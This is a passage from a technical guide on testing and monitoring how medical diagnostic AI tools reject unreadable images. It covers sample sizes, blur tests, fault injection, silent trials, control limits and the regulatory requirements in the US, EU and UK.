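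| Unreadable cases accepted | Upper limit if the test had 300 cases | Cases needed for an upper limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |

A single failure in 300 cases means that the tool has not met a 1% limit. The team should fix the number of cases in advance, because if it can keep adding cases until the result looks better, some bad tools will pass by luck.

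The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Five blurred photographs of the same patient's cataract provide little more evidence than one, so 300 photographs from 60 patients are much weaker evidence than one from each of 300 patients. The limit also applies only to the mix of faults in the test. If 250 of the photographs were blurred by cataracts and 50 by a dirty lens, the upper limit on the share of dirty-lens photographs that the tool accepts is about 6%.

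Collecting unreadable images for the test takes time. If 5% of a service's patients have them, the team has to look through about 6,000 patients to find 300. People have to pick out these images without seeing the tool's output. If the team instead uses images that the tool has already rejected, the tool will reject them all again and get a perfect score whatever its real error rate is.

Graders also have to agree on what counts as unreadable. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which an unchanged model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote. Graders who judge image quality also disagree a good deal, so they should probably settle doubtful images in the same way.

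The team needs readable test cases as well as unreadable ones, since a tool that rejected everything would pass a test made up only of unreadable cases. It should also keep the test cases away from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the quality check to suit those particular images.

### Degrading images in steps

Real cases show how often the reject option fails, but not how much blur it takes to make it fail. To find that level, a team can blur sharp photographs in steps and record what the human graders and the software do at each step. In this example, the numbers are invented and every photograph shows an eye with disease.

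| Blur | Graders can read | Software accepts | Accepted images reported as clear | False all-clears per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 10% | 10 |
| Mild | 96% | 95% | 13% | 12 |
| Moderate | 70% | 88% | 25% | 22 |
| Heavy | 20% | 60% | 45% | 27 |
| Severe | 1% | 10% | 70% | 7 |

Most of the danger comes from images of intermediate quality, where the software still accepts images that graders have judged unreadable. The worst images do the least harm because the software rejects nearly all of them. A team that tested only sharp photographs and the very worst ones would miss the problem.

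The steps should correspond to something that happens in a clinic. Hawkins and colleagues suggest relating the amount of blur to a physical cause, such as material on the camera lens. Similarly, they say that one can learn little about how a car's detector copes with rain from a mathematical proof that a model's answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 0.06.

### Why artificial blur can't replace real failures

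A blur filter usually softens the whole image evenly. A cataract also scatters light and reduces contrast, often more in one part of the image than another, and the same patient may have a narrow pupil that darkens the edges. Because real faults tend to occur together, a team that adds them to test images one at a time won't see their combined effect.

A gate trained on artificially blurred images may also have learned to recognise the blur filter, and a test with the same kind of blur will overstate its performance. The attempts to teach general models to decline had a similar problem, because training on blank images did little to stop a model from answering when it was given the wrong image.

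Artificially blurred images also come from different patients than real unreadable ones. Artificial blur starts from a good photograph, which leaves out people like the high-risk patients at Karlsburg from whom staff got no image. Blurring a healthy 40-year-old's photograph also doesn't add the effects of 30 years of diabetes.

And people can only simulate the faults they think of. It would take an unusual developer to include photographs of the curtains.

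Artificial faults are still useful because they take little effort to make, they can cover problems too rare to collect, and the team can repeat the same test after every software update.

### Breaking the rest of the system

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault to see how the system responds. It works better for missing views and lost connections than for blur, because a deleted file is the same whether it was deleted on purpose or by accident. The team should write down the correct response before each test and run the tests on a copy of the system.

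| Fault | How to create it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing view | Delete each mammogram view in turn | "View missing", with no cancer score |
| Duplicate view | Replace the right oblique view with a second left one | "View missing", although there are four images |
| Missing blood test | Delete cholesterol from a complete record | The response in the specification, such as a range of risks |
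| Blank or wrong header | Remove the patient's sex, or swap left and right | A rejection or a query to staff |
| Renamed scan | Change the description of the series | An alert that a scan has not reached the tool |
| Wrong patient | Attach another person's image | A mismatch warning |
| Lost connection | Cut the network halfway through the upload | "Not finished", then one automatic retry |
| Late result | Delay the answer until staff have opened the next patient | The result goes to the first patient |

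Some of these tests can cover every combination of missing inputs. Four mammogram views give 15 incomplete sets, counting the empty one. A risk score with 12 fields has 4,095 incomplete combinations, but testing it with each field and each pair of fields missing takes only 78 runs and would probably expose most mistakes in the code.

Deleting fields from complete records tests whether the software detects missing inputs. It is a weaker test of how accurately the software imputes the missing values, because patients with complete records may differ from those whose results are really missing.

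Network tests matter most when the diagnostic model runs outside the clinic. According to the FDA summary on Innolitics, IDx-DR's client program at the clinic sends the photographs over the internet to a server, where separate modules receive and analyse them, and the server sends the result back the same way. Each step can fail on its own, so the tester should finish by checking the patient's record as well as the tool's screen.

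### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody treating the patients sees its results, so care doesn't change. The hospital learns how well the tool works with the hospital's own cameras, network and patients, and can find faults that testers didn't anticipate.

A hospital that runs 500 cases a day through the tool will have 10,000 cases after 20 working days. If the tool rejects 200 of them, its reject rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%, which is precise enough to plan staffing. The hospital can also have people grade the quality of the accepted images and count the examinations that never reached the tool.

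A silent trial with one set of photographs per patient will overestimate the reject rate of a tool that normally prompts staff to retake poor photographs. In the IDx-DR pivotal trial, only about 62% of the people with a reference grading got a result from the first set, so a silent trial would have shown a reject rate of about 38% instead of 4%.

For the same reason, it can't show what staff will do when the tool keeps rejecting images, or whether the patients will come back. The hospital can only learn this from real use, so it makes sense to start with a few clinics and keep a human reader on every case for a while.

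Before a silent trial starts, the hospital should decide which results a senior reader will review while it runs. The tool may give a very high cancer score to a woman whom the radiologists have just cleared, and if nobody is allowed to look at the score, the hospital is storing evidence of a possible missed cancer. The hospital should accept that, with this review, a few of the tool's results may affect care during the trial.

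### Control limits for the reject rate

Once the tool is in use, the reject rate will vary from day to day by chance. A control limit marks the point at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At 500 cases a day and a 2% reject rate, the service expects 10 rejections. The usual size of the daily variation, the standard deviation, is

√(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.1

A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, here 10 + 9.4 = 19.4, so a day with 20 or more rejections should trigger an inquiry. If nothing has changed, this will happen by chance about one day in 320, or roughly one false alarm a year.

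The daily limit catches sudden faults, such as a broken camera, but is slow to catch small ones. If the true rejection rate rises to 3%, the expected count is 15 a day, and it will reach 20 on only about one day in eight. A weekly count is more sensitive. Over five days, 50 rejections are expected from 2,500 cases, with limits at 29 and 71. At a 3% rate, the expected count is 75, and the actual count will exceed the upper limit in about two weeks out of three.

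The weekly count also makes it possible to notice a fall in the rejection rate. The lower limit for a single day is 0.6, so only a day with no rejections would count as unusually low. If the rate halves to 1%, such a day will come about once every 150 days, but about three weeks in four will fall below the weekly lower limit of 29.

A service that investigates only rises in the reject rate will miss problems that lower it. Staff may have stopped submitting their worst images, somebody may have loosened the threshold to clear a backlog, or the quality check may have crashed in a way that lets every image through. A lower rate can also mean that staff are taking better photographs.

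A local problem may not show up in the service's total number of rejections. If one clinic sends ten cases a day and a dirty lens spoils half of them, the total rises from about 10 to 15 a day, which is still below the limit. Separate charts for each clinic, camera and reason for rejection would reveal the problem, but they also produce more false alarms. If 20 charts each give a false alarm every 320 days, the service will get one about every 16 days.

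### Checking the accepted and the rejected

A chart of rejections doesn't show how many unreadable images the tool accepted, so someone has to review a sample of accepted cases. A random sample gives limited information because few accepted cases are unreadable. In the service from the previous section, the gate accepts 25 of 500 unreadable cases a year, along with about 9,300 readable ones. A random audit of 300 accepted cases will include at least one unreadable case slightly more than half of the time. If the gate gets much worse and accepts 200 unreadable cases a year, the same audit will include about six.

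Random audits can reveal a serious failure but not a small one. Reviewers will find more mistakes if they also look at images that only just passed the quality check, especially those with a negative result. Another easy safeguard is to run a fixed set of known unreadable images through the live system every week, labelled as tests to keep them out of patients' records. If the tool accepts an image it used to reject, something in the system has changed.

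The clinic needs to track rejected patients until each has a final result. Of 200 patients whose images the tool rejected in March, a clinic might find in June that 150 have a result, 15 declined further tests, 20 have an appointment and 15 have none of these. The clinic needs to phone the last group. It can also use the 150 results to estimate how common the disease is among rejected patients. If the disease is twice as common in them as in everyone else, the clinic has a good reason to shorten the deadline for follow-up.

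### Counting the cases that never arrive

A tool can calculate its reject rate only from the cases it receives. In the Scottish GEMINI study, a login fault kept 4,992 examinations from reaching the AI, about 29% of those that should have gone to it. In a service that sends 500 examinations a day and has a 2% reject rate, a fault of that size would reduce arrivals to about 355 and rejections from ten to about seven. The reject rate would still be 2%, and seven rejections is within normal daily variation, so neither figure would reveal the fault.

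The remedy is to balance the books every day:

examinations performed = results + rejections + recorded failures

Suppose the X-ray machines recorded 500 examinations, but the tool logged only 494 outcomes: 481 results, 10 rejections and 3 failures. Six women then had an X-ray for which the tool logged no outcome.

The number on the left must come from a source other than the tool, such as the X-ray machine or the appointment system. IDx-DR's server software logs every transaction that passes through it, which is useful for the right-hand side, but the log omits photographs that never left the clinic. In eye screening, the appointment list is a better source than the camera because it includes patients who could not be photographed.

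The service should compare examination numbers one by one, not just the totals, because the totals still match if the software processes one woman's images twice and loses another's. It should also allow for cases still in progress at the end of the day and check the next morning that they have finished.

### What the law requires

American, European and British rules require manufacturers, in general terms, to deal with faults. But none of the binding rules described here explicitly requires a reject option, sets a maximum reject rate or requires hospitals to count the examinations that a tool never received. A hospital that wants these measures has to write them into its supplier contract and its own procedures.

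In the United States, the FDA's special controls for retinal diagnostic software are binding. As set out in the eCFR, the online version of federal regulations, they require developers to analyse hazards and plan for component failures that could lead to incorrect patient reports. Developers must also test the software under the expected conditions of use, measure how much its output varies with the user and the camera, and provide training in taking good images. In their statistical analysis, they must not treat several images from one patient as independent without good reason. The label must explain how to get good images and summarise the clinical performance for each output.

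The FDA summary for IDx-DR describes a test of how much results varied across staff and cameras, using 240 sets of images from 24 people. Results agreed 99.6% of the time, but 24 people can't include many who are hard to photograph.

The rule for software that measures iron in the liver comes closer to requiring an input gate. The software's label must include instructions for "acceptance testing of images prior to processing", according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The rule for retinal software has no equivalent line.

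The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final but, like other FDA guidance, not binding. It covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI device and how it will test them, so that each change doesn't need a new application. A manufacturer could try to include updates to its quality check in such a plan.

The FDA released a draft of its broader guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. An FDA agenda lists the final version as a second-tier priority (a "B-list" topic). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 in October, so developers still appear to be working from the draft.

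European Union device law already requires manufacturers to limit the risk when their software develops a fault, and the AI Act will add to these requirements. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the 2026 amendments left medical AI within the Act's high-risk rules. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that machinery makers obtained an exemption from the double set of rules, but medical device makers did not.

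The European Commission's *Article 15*, part of the EU AI Act, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people and other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this. The Act comes closest to a reject option in its introductory text, where *Recital 75*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation outside set boundaries. A recital helps courts to interpret a law but creates no duty of its own.

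None of this binds medical devices yet. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, signed on 8 July 2026, sets the following dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will limit where device law already gives equal protection |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start to apply to AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

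The Commission may limit the robustness duty, so its final scope for medical devices is undecided. Other products already on the market before August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep buying an older tool that has never had to meet the duty. The technical details are also unsettled. In October 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) page listed one published standard under the Act, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

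In Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are binding, and since June 2025 they have included stricter duties on manufacturers to monitor their devices in use. It is less clear whether DCB0129 and DCB0160 are binding. NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, describes compliance as legally required. NHS England's review of the standards, which is more detailed on this point, says health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. This means taking them seriously but not necessarily following every line. Parliament has since created a power to make such standards compulsory and to extend them to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions to be issued under that power.

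Those versions may also cover AI in more detail. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers, who identified AI governance as a gap in both standards and wanted stronger monitoring after a product goes live. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* page.
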